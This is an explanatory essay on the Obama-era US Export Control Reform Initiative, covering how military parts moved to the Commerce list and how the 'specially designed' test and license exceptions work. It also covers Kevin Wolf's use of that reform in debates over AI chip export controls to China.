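# The Obama-era Export Control Reform Initiative as a model for AI export controls

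## Why the United States rewrote its export controls after 2009

Between 2009 and 2016, the Obama administration's Export Control Reform Initiative rewrote the lists of military and dual-use goods, such as aircraft parts and tank brake pads, that companies may need a license to export. Its largest effect was to move thousands of less sensitive military items, mostly parts and components, from the State Department's strict list to the Commerce Department's more flexible one. The reform entered the debate over AI because Kevin Wolf, a Commerce official who did much of the drafting, now draws on it when he argues about export controls on AI chips, the machines that make them, and AI models.

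### What an export control is

Wolf's testimony *Modernizing Export Controls* (2018) defines export controls as rules on the movement of goods, technology, software and services to particular destinations, end users and end uses, for the sake of national security and foreign policy. The item can be a machine, a blueprint or a piece of code. The destination is the country it goes to, the end user is whoever finally receives it, and the end use is what that person or firm does with it. Together, these four facts determine whether an exporter needs a license, which is the government's permission for the transaction.

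Wolf gives the example of a machine tool that can make a part for an airliner or the skin of a missile. Officials call such an item "dual-use". A government might let the tool go to an ally without a license, require a license for a rival, and refuse it to a missile builder anywhere. Commerce may also block a product that appears on no control list if the customer works on weapons proliferation. The rules still apply to many items after they leave the country, so a buyer abroad may need American permission to pass them on to a third country.

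### Two lists, two departments

The United States ran two such systems in 2009, and it still does. The State Department's Munitions List covers weapons and other defense articles, and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) set strict terms for exporting them. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* (2020) explains that nearly every item needs a license, whoever the buyer is, and that any company that makes a listed item must register with the department and pay a yearly fee even if it exports nothing.

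The Commerce Control List covers dual-use goods and mostly describes them by technical thresholds. Whether a license is needed depends on both the item and the destination country. Commerce's rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), had a weak legal basis. The 1979 act that authorized them lapsed in 2001, and presidents then kept them in force by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year.

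Much of the problem was how the Munitions List described items. Many entries classified items by intent, so State controlled anything designed or modified for military use, and catch-all phrases extended that control to parts. A brake pad for the M1A1 tank therefore needed a license for export to any country, while a virtually identical pad for a fire truck could go almost anywhere without one. *President Obama Lays the Foundation for a New Export Control System*, a White House statement from August 2010, gave this example and complained that the government devoted the same resources to protecting the pad as to protecting the tank.

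Licensing aircraft parts individually created a lot of paperwork. The government required separate licenses for an F-16's latches and lug nuts even after it had approved the sale of the aircraft. Agencies issued almost 130,000 licenses in 2009, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet on the President's Export Control Reform Initiative*. Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, said in *Remarks by Secretary Gates to the Business Executives for National Security* (2010) that the government approved well over 95 percent of applications for exports to NATO and European Union countries. He also described a British C-17 transport that sat disabled in Australia for hours, even though the spare part was available, because US law required the Australians to seek permission before making the repair.

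Foreign manufacturers could avoid US export controls by no longer buying American parts. Wolf (2011), in *Remarks of Kevin Wolf*, described the "see-through" rule to a German audience. Under this rule, an American part from the Munitions List stayed controlled inside a foreign product, whatever the part was worth. One minor component could thus give the US government a say in where a European company sold a whole satellite. Some companies designed the American parts out and advertised their satellites as "ITAR-free". It is hard to tell how much business US suppliers lost this way, because Gates and Wolf gave examples but no totals, and the Congressional Research Service reports the satellite case as the industry's claim.

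Having two lists also made it unclear which agency had jurisdiction over some items, and disputes held up decisions for months and sometimes years. Gates described an exporter who deliberately shipped a carbon composite used in ballistic missile nose cones without a license and escaped prosecution by presenting contradictory rulings from two agencies. State, Commerce and the Treasury each issued licenses without seeing the others', so none of them knew everything the government had approved or, worse, refused.

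Almost everyone agreed that the export control system was broken, but they disagreed about what was wrong with it, which mattered once the reform needed votes. Critics variously called the system too restrictive, not restrictive enough, and obsolete. In 2007, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, put it on a list of high-risk programs, citing poor coordination and the lack of any systematic way to tell whether the controls worked.

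### The Gates plan

In July 2009 Gates and James Jones, the national security adviser, urged President Obama to take the problem on, as Representative Howard Berman recalled in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Export Controls, Arms Sales, and Reform* (2011). Obama announced a review on August 13. On April 20, 2010, Gates presented the resulting plan, whose four parts officials came to call the "four singularities":

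- one control list, in place of State's and Commerce's;
- one licensing agency for both munitions and dual-use goods;
- one agency to coordinate enforcement, which several departments then shared;
- one information technology system, so that every reviewer could see the same applications.

Gates made the case on security grounds. In 1982, as the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, he had found that the list of controlled technologies was too long for the agency to monitor and included goods anyone could buy at Radio Shack. Licensing officers and investigators are always few, and he argued that freeing them from the easy 95 percent of cases would let them concentrate on the other 5 percent. He wanted stricter controls on fewer, more critical items, an approach the White House described as "high walls around a smaller yard".

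The argument depends on both shortening the control list and better protecting what remains on it. An administration can shorten the list by publishing a rule, but better protection requires officials to turn to the harder cases and other countries that sell the same technology to restrict it too. The Western allies had once jointly restricted sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee known as COCOM, but Gates acknowledged that this consensus had collapsed and that the United States was now "pretty much alone". He hoped that a simpler American system would win some partners back.

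The plan had three phases. In the first two, the executive branch would use its existing powers to harmonize definitions, restructure the two lists so that they matched, and begin linking the computer systems. It would have to notify Congress before removing anything from the Munitions List, and it would need funding. The third phase, which would merge the lists and open the new agency, required legislation. Gates hoped to have that legislation by the end of 2010.

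Jones gave more details about the agency on June 30, 2010. SpaceNews reported that it would be an independent body under a board of Cabinet members, and that its leaders would be nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. According to the trade newsletter WTTL's *Most Functions to Be Move out of BIS Under Export Reforms* (2010), the announcement ended a rumor that had worried exporters, that State would take over Commerce's licensing work.

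The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the dual-use controls, handled the work at Commerce. Its head, Under Secretary Eric Hirschhorn, recruited Wolf from private law practice. Wolf served as Assistant Secretary for Export Administration from 2010 to 2017. CSET, a Georgetown University research center where he was later a fellow, lists him among the reform's primary drafters, and Hirschhorn called him "a prime mover" in *Prepared Remarks of Eric L. Hirschhorn* (2016). But the Pentagon led the teams that reviewed the Munitions List category by category, and State had to publish its own half of every change. The first rewritten categories, for aircraft and gas turbine engines, took effect on October 15, 2013.

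### What became of the four goals

Hirschhorn told exporters in October 2016 that the reform had succeeded where earlier administrations had achieved moderate success at most. The reform's record against its own 2010 plan is more mixed.

The single computer system came closest to being achieved. State moved its licensing database onto the Defense Department's platform in July 2013, and Commerce followed. Officials also combined the government's separate lists of restricted foreign parties into one that exporters could search. Under the plan, exporters would still file through separate Commerce and State portals, which were to be linked later.

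Obama created the Export Enforcement Coordination Center by executive order in November 2010 to coordinate enforcement, and it opened in March 2012 inside the Department of Homeland Security. The investigators stayed in Commerce, Homeland Security and the FBI rather than merging into a single agency. In March 2019 the GAO found that the center had still not settled its procedures for working with the intelligence agencies.

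Agencies never merged the two control lists, but they did most of the hard work toward a single list and made the border between the two clearer. They rewrote most of the Munitions List as a "positive list", which names items by objective features such as horsepower or wavelength, and moved what no longer belonged there to a new set of Commerce entries, the 600 series. They shelved a plan to sort both lists into three matching tiers, based on how much military advantage an item gave and how widely other countries sold it. Officials would reportedly have had to settle the tier of every munitions item before they could publish a single revised category.

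The government never created the single licensing agency. When Wolf addressed Congress in 2018, he was still convinced that one agency with one set of regulations would work better.

Munitions controls and dual-use controls rested on different statutes, and only Congress could put both under a new agency. Moving an item from one list to the other, however, required only 30 days' notice to two congressional committees. The administration could therefore move many items without a vote, and it focused on doing so.

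It is less clear whether Congress would have voted for the rest. At the committee's hearing in May 2011, the chairman, Ileana Ros-Lehtinen, said that nobody had made a compelling case for wholesale restructuring, least of all for a "costly and perhaps unaccountable new Federal bureaucracy". She preferred a modest bill to loosen controls on rivets, wire and bolts. Berman, the senior Democrat and a supporter of the reform, also had doubts about the single agency. The Arms Control Association's *House Takes Up Export Reform Debate* reported that he asked whether it would remove the checks and balances of having several departments review a license. The Pentagon's witness, James Miller, replied that each department would continue to raise its own concerns.

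The two sides disagreed more deeply about China. Representative Ed Royce told the same hearing that the Commerce and State Departments had been naive about Beijing, and that the whole effort should focus on China. Robert Shaw, an export control specialist, thought the dispute between those who wanted a competitive industry and those who wanted to contain rivals could stall anything that needed legislation. In *WMD Nonproliferation*, he judged that a merger of the lists was highly unlikely in the near term because some in Congress feared that adversaries would exploit looser controls.

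The one related change that Congress enacted fits this reading. In 1998, after a House inquiry found that American satellite makers had improperly passed missile know-how to China, Congress placed commercial communications satellites on the Munitions List by law. Congress lifted that requirement in a defense act that Obama signed in January 2013, after a Pentagon and State Department review found most of the risk acceptable. The same act barred the export of those satellites to China.

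Congress was only part of the reason the single agency was never created. WTTL (2011) reported that most members at the May hearing supported the reform effort in spite of the chairman. Two years later a Pentagon official, James Hursch, told the committee that national security would not be served "if we stop halfway", as SpaceNews reported. But Thomas Kelly of the State Department said at the same hearing that the administration had not decided when to seek the legislation, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Export Control Reform* (2013). The Congressional Research Service (2014) noted that the administration had reportedly drafted a bill by early 2014, but no export control reform bill was introduced in Congress during 2013. On the day of Gates's speech, the Export Law Blog's *One List to Rule Them All, One Agency to Find Them* (2010) had predicted that the plan would die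 slowly on the Senate floor, but it never got that far. Most likely, the administration doubted it would win a vote and chose the long list review, which did not need one.

### What came after

Firearms, artillery and ammunition were the last major items to move off the Munitions List. The Obama administration left office without changing the three categories that covered them. The Trump administration proposed the change in May 2018 and published the final rules on January 23, 2020.

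The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which became law on August 13, gave Commerce's controls the permanent legal basis they had lacked since 2001. Despite its name, it was separate from the Obama-era reform, and it neither merged the control lists nor created a single agency. Royce, by then the committee's chairman, introduced the original bill, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *America First Moves to Export Controls* (2018) observed that it did little for the reform's original goals. It aimed to keep emerging technologies from adversaries, above all China. At the hearing on the bill, members worried about Chinese and Russian efforts to acquire American robotics and artificial intelligence, according to Skadden's *House Committee Holds Hearing on Export Control Reform Bill* (2018).

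Wolf, by then back in private practice, testified in favor of the bill. He conceded that the reform had put extra effort into military items but only the traditional effort into new commercial technologies, a gap the bill was meant to fill. He said that he and his colleagues had often talked about reviewing the entire dual-use list just as thoroughly, but military priorities and a shortage of resources had prevented it.

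## How the reform moved military items to the Commerce list

The Pentagon led the review of the Munitions List. For each of the list's 21 categories, which included aircraft, warships and military electronics, a team that included experts from the military services decided which articles still needed State's strict controls. The review mainly targeted the list's catch-all phrases. Hirschhorn (2013), in *Remarks of Eric L. Hirschhorn Under Secretary for Industry and Security*, said that these phrases accounted for more than half of the 85,000 licenses State issued each year.

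### Sorting the Munitions List

An article could stay on the Munitions List if it was inherently military and important enough to warrant State's controls. It could also stay if it belonged to a type with civilian uses but had features that gave the United States a critical military or intelligence advantage and that almost no other country could supply. Articles that met neither test but were specially designed for military use generally went to the Commerce list's 600 series.

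The Munitions List became a more positive list partly because its catch-all phrases moved to Commerce along with the parts. Some companies complained that this left the Commerce list no more positive than before. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2013), the final rule for the first items to move, responds that it would be physically impossible to name every part ever designed for every military item. It adds that dropping the catch-alls would have accidentally freed some parts from control. Positive lists also go out of date as technology spreads, so both departments have to keep revising them.

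For each category, State and Commerce published matching proposals, took public comments, notified Congress and issued matching final rules, most of which took effect about six months later. Commerce proposed the framework for the 600 series in July 2011. The first final rules, for aircraft and engines, came out on April 16, 2013, and Commerce's rule alone filled about 80 pages of the Federal Register.

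The agencies changed the rules in response to public comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received 43 comments on its 2011 framework. Exporters pointed out that moving items to the Commerce list would make some shipments harder, because State's exemptions were sometimes broader than Commerce's, and State's licenses lasted four years while Commerce's lasted two. In *Proposed Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2012), BIS accepted the principle that Commerce's rules should not be more restrictive than State's for less important items. It widened several exceptions and extended its licenses to four years. Comments on the military electronics proposal led to so many changes that the agencies published it twice.

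Companies also had to reclassify their products, retrain staff and change their databases. They asked for between 120 days and four years, and BIS gave them 180 days. BIS expected State to let many companies keep using existing licenses for about two years. A State license could also cover Commerce-controlled parts that traveled with a munitions item for use in it, so a company exporting a fighter jet with its spares would not need separate licenses from State and Commerce.

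### How to read a 600 series entry

Every entry on the Commerce Control List has a five-character number. The entry for military aircraft is 9A610:

- **9** is the list's category for aerospace and propulsion.
- **A** is the product group for equipment and components. The other groups are B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology.
- **6** marks the entry as part of the 600 series.
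- **10** is the number for aircraft on the munitions list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of 41 countries (as of 2017) that coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods.

Most allies already number their own lists this way, and BIS hoped the match would help multinational companies. The entry for engines, 9A619, is an exception because it takes its last two digits from Category XIX of the US Munitions List.

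In each entry, paragraphs .a to .w name specific items. Paragraph .x covers parts and accessories that are "specially designed" for a military item but not named in another paragraph. Paragraph .y lists parts of so little military importance that they need a license for only a few destinations. The same kind of part can be treated differently depending on its use. For example, BIS thought that hoses for military vehicles might belong in .y, but that some hoses for military aircraft had more military importance. Apart from the .y parts, 600 series items need a license for every country except Canada, unless an exception applies.

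### The "specially designed" test

Most of the items that moved were parts, so the reform depended heavily on the definition of "specially designed." Companies had disagreed about the phrase for decades, and two of them sent BIS the minutes of a 1975 COCOM meeting to support their reading. Some applied it to any part with a slight change in shape, while others applied it only to parts with no other use. BIS wanted a test that would lead ten people with the same facts to the same answer.

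The result is a two-step test known as "catch and release". The first step, the catch, is deliberately broad and covers any item whose development gave it the properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance described in a control list entry. This criterion matters mostly for complete machines and materials. The catch also covers any part, accessory or software for use in or with a listed item, even the screws in a tank.

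A part then escapes if any one of six exclusions applies:

1. The government has ruled that the part is not specially designed. A company can ask for such a ruling, and Commerce, State and Defense must all agree.
2. It is a fastener or another basic part, such as a bolt, washer, spring or wire, whatever its shape.
3. It does the same job equally well, with the same or equivalent form and fit, as a part in a product that is already in production and is either on no control list or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons.
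4. Its developers knew that it would go into both controlled products and products with little or no control.
5. They developed it for general use, with no particular product in mind.
6. They knew that it would go only into products with little or no control.

Hirschhorn told exporters that they could usually apply the "specially designed" test without knowing what the designers had intended. This is true for a part with a civilian equivalent. But a company that designs a part for both markets and sells it first to an air force must prove that intention with documents from the time of the design. BIS admitted that this was a "more aggressive control stance" than many exporters thought already applied, and that the number of specially designed items might rise.

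The law firm Orrick's *U.S. Government Begins Implementing Export Control Reforms* (2013) called the provision "elaborate and unnatural" in a reform meant to simplify. According to the Congressional Research Service, Wolf had conceded in July 2012 that the concept was "inherently difficult to apply in reality" and did not fit the goal of a truly positive list. That summer, BIS asked the public whether the components could be listed individually instead. It received four comments, two of them doubtful, and kept the test.

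### What changed for the exporter

A license exception lets a company ship without applying for a license if it meets published conditions. The most important one for the reform was Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which Commerce created in 2011. For 600 series items, it covers exports to 36 countries, all of them NATO allies or other members of the main export control regimes.

The conditions are stricter for military items than for dual-use goods. The item must ultimately be for the US government, a person in the United States, or the armed forces, police or a similar agency of one of the 36 governments. Every foreign party to the sale must have appeared on an earlier license that State or Commerce approved. The exporter must tell the buyer how the item is classified, and the buyer must agree in writing to follow the US rules. A private buyer must also consent to US inspections. Complete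 aircraft qualify only after the US government has approved the model, and very large contracts for major equipment do not qualify.

The other big change was in how the US controls foreign products that contain American parts. State's "see-through" rule still applies to parts that stayed on the Munitions List. Parts that moved came under Commerce's de minimis rule, which frees a foreign product from US control if controlled American content makes up no more than 25 percent of its value. BIS first proposed a lower limit of 10 percent for military parts, but fourteen commenters said working with two limits would be very burdensome or even impossible. BIS settled on 25 percent for most destinations and zero for countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

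Some commenters warned that the zero limit would still drive foreign manufacturers away from American parts, because manufacturers choose parts early and design for the strictest limit they might face. BIS replied that State's limit had been zero for every country, so the new rule removed most of the incentive to avoid American parts. That incentive remains for a manufacturer that wants to sell military equipment to China, but BIS did not want to make those sales easier.

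BIS reviews applications to send 600 series items to an arms-embargoed country under the terms of that embargo and generally denies them. Most license exceptions are also unavailable. For China, even the minor parts in paragraph .y need a license. One commenter asked BIS to require a license only for parts meant for a military end use, but BIS refused because it presumed that any 600 series part was for military use. By 2020 the same requirement covered Russia and Venezuela, according to the Federal Register's *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls for Military End Use* (2020).

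### One aircraft part under the old and new rules

Suppose an American company makes an actuator that moves part of the landing gear and was designed only for the F-16. Before October 2013, the Munitions List covered the actuator because it was designed for a military aircraft.

Under the new rules, the company first checks whether the revised Munitions List names the actuator, and then whether paragraphs .a to .w or .y of entry 9A610 do. Suppose neither names it. The catch applies because the actuator goes into a military aircraft. None of the releases applies, because the actuator is not a fastener, no civilian aircraft uses an equivalent, the company's records show that it developed the part only for the F-16, and the government has not ruled otherwise. The actuator therefore belongs in 9A610.x, and the export rules that apply to it depend on its destination.

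| Shipment | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| To the Belgian air force, for its own F-16s | State license | No license if the sale meets the STA conditions; otherwise a Commerce license |
| To a Belgian company that builds it into a training aircraft for Brazil's air force | State license for the actuator, and State's permission to sell the aircraft to Brazil | Commerce license for the actuator; no US permission to sell the aircraft if controlled American content is 25 percent or less |
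| To China, alone or inside the training aircraft | State's permission needed; the arms embargo applies | Commerce license needed; general policy of denial, whatever share of the aircraft is American |

In the Brazilian sale, the exporter cannot use STA for the first shipment and still needs a license. Belgium is one of the 36 countries, but the final user is in Brazil, which is not. The gain comes later, when the Belgian company sells the finished aircraft.

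### Whether this was a decontrol

"This is not a decontrol", Hirschhorn said in 2013, and he repeated the point in *A Changing Landscape*, a 2014 presentation. He was right about China, as the actuator example shows. For close allies, the reform loosened controls without removing them, by replacing many licenses with conditions that the exporter has to meet.

The claim is weakest for the simplest parts. Hirschhorn's example of a less sensitive item that the new rules would control more sensibly was a bolt for an F-16. But the "specially designed" test releases bolts whatever their shape, so the bolt would normally fall outside the 600 series. Only Commerce's general restrictions, such as those on embargoed countries and dangerous end users, would apply.

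The reform also tightened some controls. BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to the 600 series. If a foreign factory makes a 600 series item directly from American 600 series technology, sending it to China now requires the same license as sending an American-made one. The later *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* for the fire control, lasers and imaging category expanded the controls on certain software and technology for dual-use infrared detection.

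In 2012 Commerce created a temporary class, 0Y521, for items, typically emerging technologies, that no list covered but that might give a significant military or intelligence advantage. An item's control lapses after a year unless officials write a permanent entry or extend it. They can extend it for up to two more years if the United States has asked the relevant international regime to adopt the control too. They can extend it beyond that only if the head of BIS decides that national security or foreign policy requires it.

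### What the reform achieved

By February 2016 the agencies had revised 18 of the 21 categories, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Export Control Reform Update* (2016). Fifteen were in force, and the number of licenses at State in those categories had fallen by 56 percent. The other three were out for public comment.

This is the clearest measure of the reform's effect, but it overstates the drop for the government as a whole because some of the work moved to Commerce. Hirschhorn's 2014 presentation reported that Commerce's new munitions division processed over 3,900 licenses between October 15, 2013 and May 31, 2014, when only six categories were in force. The two figures cover different periods and categories, so they cannot be used to calculate a net reduction.

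Commerce's formal deadlines were no shorter than State's. A 2008 presidential directive required State to decide within 60 days, with some exceptions, while Commerce's process allows up to 90 days if agencies disagree and appeal. Any large saving in time therefore had to come mainly from shipments that no longer needed a license. Companies could also apply to Commerce before they had a purchase order, so review could begin earlier. Hirschhorn expected the October 2013 government shutdown to slow processing in the short run.

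The evidence on trade is thinner. Hirschhorn's presentation counted 25,428 transactions worth $997.2 million in those first seven and a half months, or about $39,000 each. That average is consistent with a trade made up largely of parts, but without a comparable figure from before the reform, it can't show whether exports grew. The industry's best-known figure on the damage done by the old rules is the Aerospace Industries Association's estimate that the American share of world satellite exports fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent a decade later. Hirschhorn blamed the 1998 law that put satellites on the Munitions List, "along with other factors", but the two percentages don't show how much of the decline was due to the law.

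### The enforcement problem

A license application lets officials examine a buyer before anything ships, so fewer applications could make illegal exports harder to catch. In *Leveraging U.S. Export Control Reform*, Shaw examined how the reform affected Homeland Security Investigations and the other agencies that enforce export controls against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. He saw both new challenges and opportunities for them.

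The risk is easiest to see with STA. The exporter classifies the part, decides whether the sale meets the conditions and ships it. Officials may first hear of the sale from the customs filing, shortly before the part leaves the country. No licensing officer has had a chance to notice a mistake by the exporter or a buyer's plan to pass the part on.

Officials had made their case before Shaw's study appeared. In 2013, Hirschhorn argued that the letters between exporter and buyer create the paper trail that enforcement needs. Exporters must report every 600 series shipment, whatever its value, except shipments of .y parts, and the customs computer rejects any filing that claims an exception 600 series items are not eligible for. A new unit at Commerce gathers intelligence on foreign buyers, and BIS had trained about 200 customs officers in the new rules.

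These measures should catch careless exporters and help prosecutors afterward. They are weaker against someone willing to lie in the filing, though such a person might lie on a license application too. Foreign buyers must have appeared on an earlier license, but exporters cannot look this up because the law generally keeps licensing records confidential. Some exporters suggested that the customs computer could check, but BIS said this was not yet feasible and expected exporters to ask their customers.

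Much also depends on whether Commerce has enough staff to follow up. The reform cut the number of licenses at State, but BIS said in its budget request for 2017 that its new responsibilities had increased its licensing and enforcement workload. Its enforcement office then had nine field offices in the United States and officers in six foreign countries.

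## The case for using the reform as a model for AI

Wolf draws on the reform at a few points in his testimony on chips and China, but he does not offer it as a template for AI controls. The clearest comparison is an analogy to Gates's speech of April 2010. Wolf (2021), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, urged the Biden administration to define "national security" for controls on commercial technology going to China, and to have a senior official announce the definition. The Gates speech "guided our efforts and mission for the next seven years," he wrote, and officials went back to it when they doubted that the reform was on track. But he added that the reform was "very different than the current issue". Wolf (2023), in *Testimony before the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, repeated the analogy and the caveat.

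According to the 2021 testimony, Defense, State and Commerce always briefed allies on the reform together for the first several years, so that "there was no risk that one agency was going in a different direction". Wolf wanted the same coordination in talks about China. The third comparison involves AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Wolf (2024), in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, called the AUKUS export control changes "the logical and policy extension of the Obama Administration's Export Control Reform efforts".

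Wolf only implies the rest of the link between the reform and AI controls. Like the reform's designers, he recommends clear rules, review by several agencies and easier trade with allies, but he argues mostly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and his decades in the field, not from the reform's results.

Others have used the history of export controls differently. According to FreightWaves' *Exporters' input 'valuable' to BIS*, Hirschhorn told the Senate Banking Committee that industry's input had been "extraordinarily valuable" in his seven years on the reform, but he was talking about export rules in general. Representative Michael McCaul's proposals for joint controls on emerging technology drew on the Cold War committee COCOM, according to WTTL's *McCaul Report Calls for Export Control Reform*.

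Wolf also has a professional interest in the subject. The witness list in House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Export Control Loopholes* (2025) identifies him as a partner at Akin Gump, a law firm where he advises exporters. He says he does not testify on behalf of any client. In 2023 he told the Senate that he supports more controls because he believes in them, and because controls that allies share put American companies on equal terms with foreign rivals. The second reason also serves his clients' interests, which are relevant to his argument that controls the United States imposes alone usually fail in the end. Congress, however, wrote much the same judgment into ECRA.

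### The chip controls he wants to make more effective

In October 2022, BIS set out to stop China from developing or producing advanced chips, the machines that make them, supercomputers, and advanced computing items such as the graphics processors (GPUs) used for AI. It added items to the control list and also restricted unlisted goods for certain uses, sales to named companies, and foreign-made products that depend on US technology. Americans now needed a license to help a Chinese plant make advanced chips, even if every tool in the plant was foreign and uncontrolled.

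BIS updated the rules in October 2023 to cover many more types of chip and to require licenses for shipments to countries in the Middle East and elsewhere that might pass the chips on to China. It also applied the controls to companies headquartered in China, wherever they took delivery.

Wolf calls these "strategic" controls. A "classical" control covers an item with a direct link to a weapon, such as the radiation-hardened chip that a missile needs. A strategic control covers items further back in one particular country's supply chain. These might include the supercomputer that helps engineers design the missile, the supercomputer's chips, the machines that make those chips, and the parts of those machines.

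The reform dealt mainly with classical controls, because most of the items its teams reviewed were military. Wolf probably meant this by "very different". He told the commission in 2021 that a debate about controls with no tie to weapons was in "uncharted waters".

### State the objective first

Officials who want to stop a missile program can start with the missile and work out which components and machines it needs. If the goal is something like staying ahead of China in AI, they have no obvious place to stop, because each technology comes in thousands of variations, most with civilian uses. Wolf argues that without a clear objective, agency staff will struggle to write the rules and diplomats will have no way to persuade allies.

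By 2024 he thought the United States had largely met this condition. In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced chips, and the October rules followed from that goal.

Allies were harder to convince. Wolf reported that most people he met at conferences abroad saw no security reason for the chip controls. A typical comment was, "North Korea is a threat. China is a market." These are one lawyer's impressions, as he acknowledges, but they suggest that announcing an objective to allies is not enough to persuade them. Gates could build on decades of agreement among allies that fighter jets and their parts need controls, while Sullivan had no such agreement about graphics processors.

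Announcing an objective can also backfire, because companies that learn which technology the government will restrict next may move its development abroad before the restriction takes effect. Wolf calls this the "export control Heisenberg Effect" and accepts that officials may have to stay vague until a rule is ready. The reform faced less of this risk because it mostly made exporting to allies easier.

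### Write rules that exporters can follow

The reform's drafters wanted rules that exporters would all read the same way. Wolf considers the chip rules "among the most complex and novel export control regulations ever published". He accepts that some complexity is necessary, because a rule tailored to a complicated supply chain can't be short. But he says complexity makes some companies give up harmless sales and others break the rules by mistake, and that prosecutors may avoid cases they think a jury won't understand.

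The foreign direct product rule is his main example. By February 2023 there were essentially ten versions of it, each extending US control to a different set of foreign-made items. The earlier ones included the reform's own extension to military and satellite items. One simplification he has floated is to presume that US rules cover any item containing a semiconductor if it is going to a destination, user or use that one of the ten versions targets. Although he is a lawyer for exporters, he is suggesting a broader rule, which would be simpler because exporters would no longer have to investigate how the chip was made.

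Wolf also wants agencies to consult technical experts before they issue new controls. The reform supports this, because public comments led BIS to widen exceptions and rewrite whole proposals. But for the October 2022 rule, BIS cited urgency and deliberately avoided the part of ECRA that requires public comment first. Months of comment would have given Chinese buyers time to stock up, a problem that hardly arises when a rule moves aircraft parts from one list to another.

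Even a clear list of controlled goods has limited effect when many of the goods that a chip plant uses are widely available. Wolf therefore favors more controls based on the end use or the end user. He concedes that end-use controls are harder to follow, because exporters have no list to check.

### Let several agencies decide

Commerce issues licenses for dual-use goods, but it reviews applications with Defense, State and Energy. If their staffs disagree, the case can go to an Operating Committee of more senior career officials. An agency that objects to the result can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where an assistant-secretary-level official from each of the four agencies has one vote. Further appeals go to a cabinet-level board and then to the president.

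Wolf (2023) reports in *Kevin Wolf Testimony Before the House Foreign Affairs Oversight and Accountability Subcommittee* that BIS processed 41,446 licenses in fiscal year 2021. Agencies escalated 568 of those cases, or 1.4 percent, to the Operating Committee, and 80 of the 568, or about one in 500 of all cases, went on to the Advisory Committee. Wolf chaired the Advisory Committee from 2010 to 2017 and says that almost all its decisions were unanimous.

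He sees the process as protection against political or commercial pressure, since the other agencies can object if one gives in. The figures show that agencies rarely took disputes to the highest level, but not whether the decisions were right. They also cover all kinds of goods, in a year before the chip rules existed. The process dates from the 1990s, before the reform, which brought thousands of military parts into it.

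In 2023 Wolf still favored a single licensing agency, but he called it "a subject for another day".

### Bring allies along and keep industrial policy out

Wolf mainly argues that the United States rarely keeps a monopoly on a commercial technology for long. If it alone stops selling a product to China, a foreign company makes the sale instead and spends the income on research. Foreign manufacturers also start to replace American parts and tools so that US rules no longer apply to them, as some satellite makers did before the reform.

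Chipmaking tools are the best test so far. Japan and the Netherlands adopted their own controls on some advanced tools in 2023, but neither country restricted its citizens' services to Chinese chip plants or adopted the matching end-use or end-user controls. ASML, the Dutch toolmaker, sold most of its deep ultraviolet immersion machines to China in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation told a House hearing in November 2025 that the result was the "worst of both worlds", with American firms losing revenue while China advanced, according to Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025).

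The ASML figure supports the claim that gaps between allies weaken the controls. It is weaker evidence that American companies lost business, because Dutch and Japanese firms dominate the market for that kind of machine. Wolf said in 2024 that he had little data on lost jobs that he could share, and that the government did not know the answer.

Wolf supports unilateral controls in urgent cases, to protect human rights, and where the United States has a unique advantage. He says they are almost always effective in the short term where American industry dominates. Others would use that dominance to extend US rules to companies in allied countries.

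He opposes industrial policy because he needs allies to cooperate. No ally will restrict its own companies just to help American ones, so a control with that purpose stays unilateral and hurts the industry it was supposed to help. Many of the foreign officials and experts he meets already suspect such a motive. At the November 2025 hearing, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove argued that President Trump had turned export controls into a negotiating tool, and that other countries might now see new controls as a restart of the trade war.

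The line is hard to draw, as Wolf admits, because the new controls cover commercial products. In 2021 he said the United States and its allies should start to weigh "economic considerations of common interest", given China's subsidies for key industries. So his rule excludes protectionism but allows economic reasons that allies share.

### What Wolf proposes

His most ambitious proposal is a new export control regime. Most allies can legally control little beyond the items on the four existing regimes' lists and support for weapons of mass destruction. Changes to those lists require consensus, so Russia can block them in the three regimes it belongs to, including the Wassenaar Arrangement.

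In 2021 Wolf preferred a separate group of countries for each technology over a new regime. He changed his position after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when a coalition of countries (38 by May 2023) restricted exports of ordinary commercial goods to Russia. In 2022, he and Emily Weinstein, a colleague at CSET, proposed a fifth regime in "COCOM's Daughter". It would cover items that Russia blocks the existing regimes from controlling, strategic technologies, and goods that governments use to abuse human rights.

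Critics objected that countries would have no reason to join a new regime, since membership would cost their companies sales and might provoke Chinese retaliation. Wolf considers the fear of retaliation legitimate and replies that members could trade more freely with each other in return. The allies' controls on Russia are an encouraging but limited precedent, because they came about only after an invasion. Even then, most allies had to use their sanctions laws because their export control laws were too narrow. Wolf therefore wants the G7 and other allies to adopt common standards for the legal powers and staff that an export control agency should have, whether or not a new regime follows.

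A looser form of coordination has begun to appear. By spring 2024, Britain, France, Spain and Japan had each announced controls on items such as quantum computers and chipmaking equipment that Russia and others had kept off the Wassenaar list. Wolf counted this as a victory, though the national lists did not quite match. The idea has also reached Congress. In June 2026, Baumgartner's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed a provision on aligning hardware controls with other countries.

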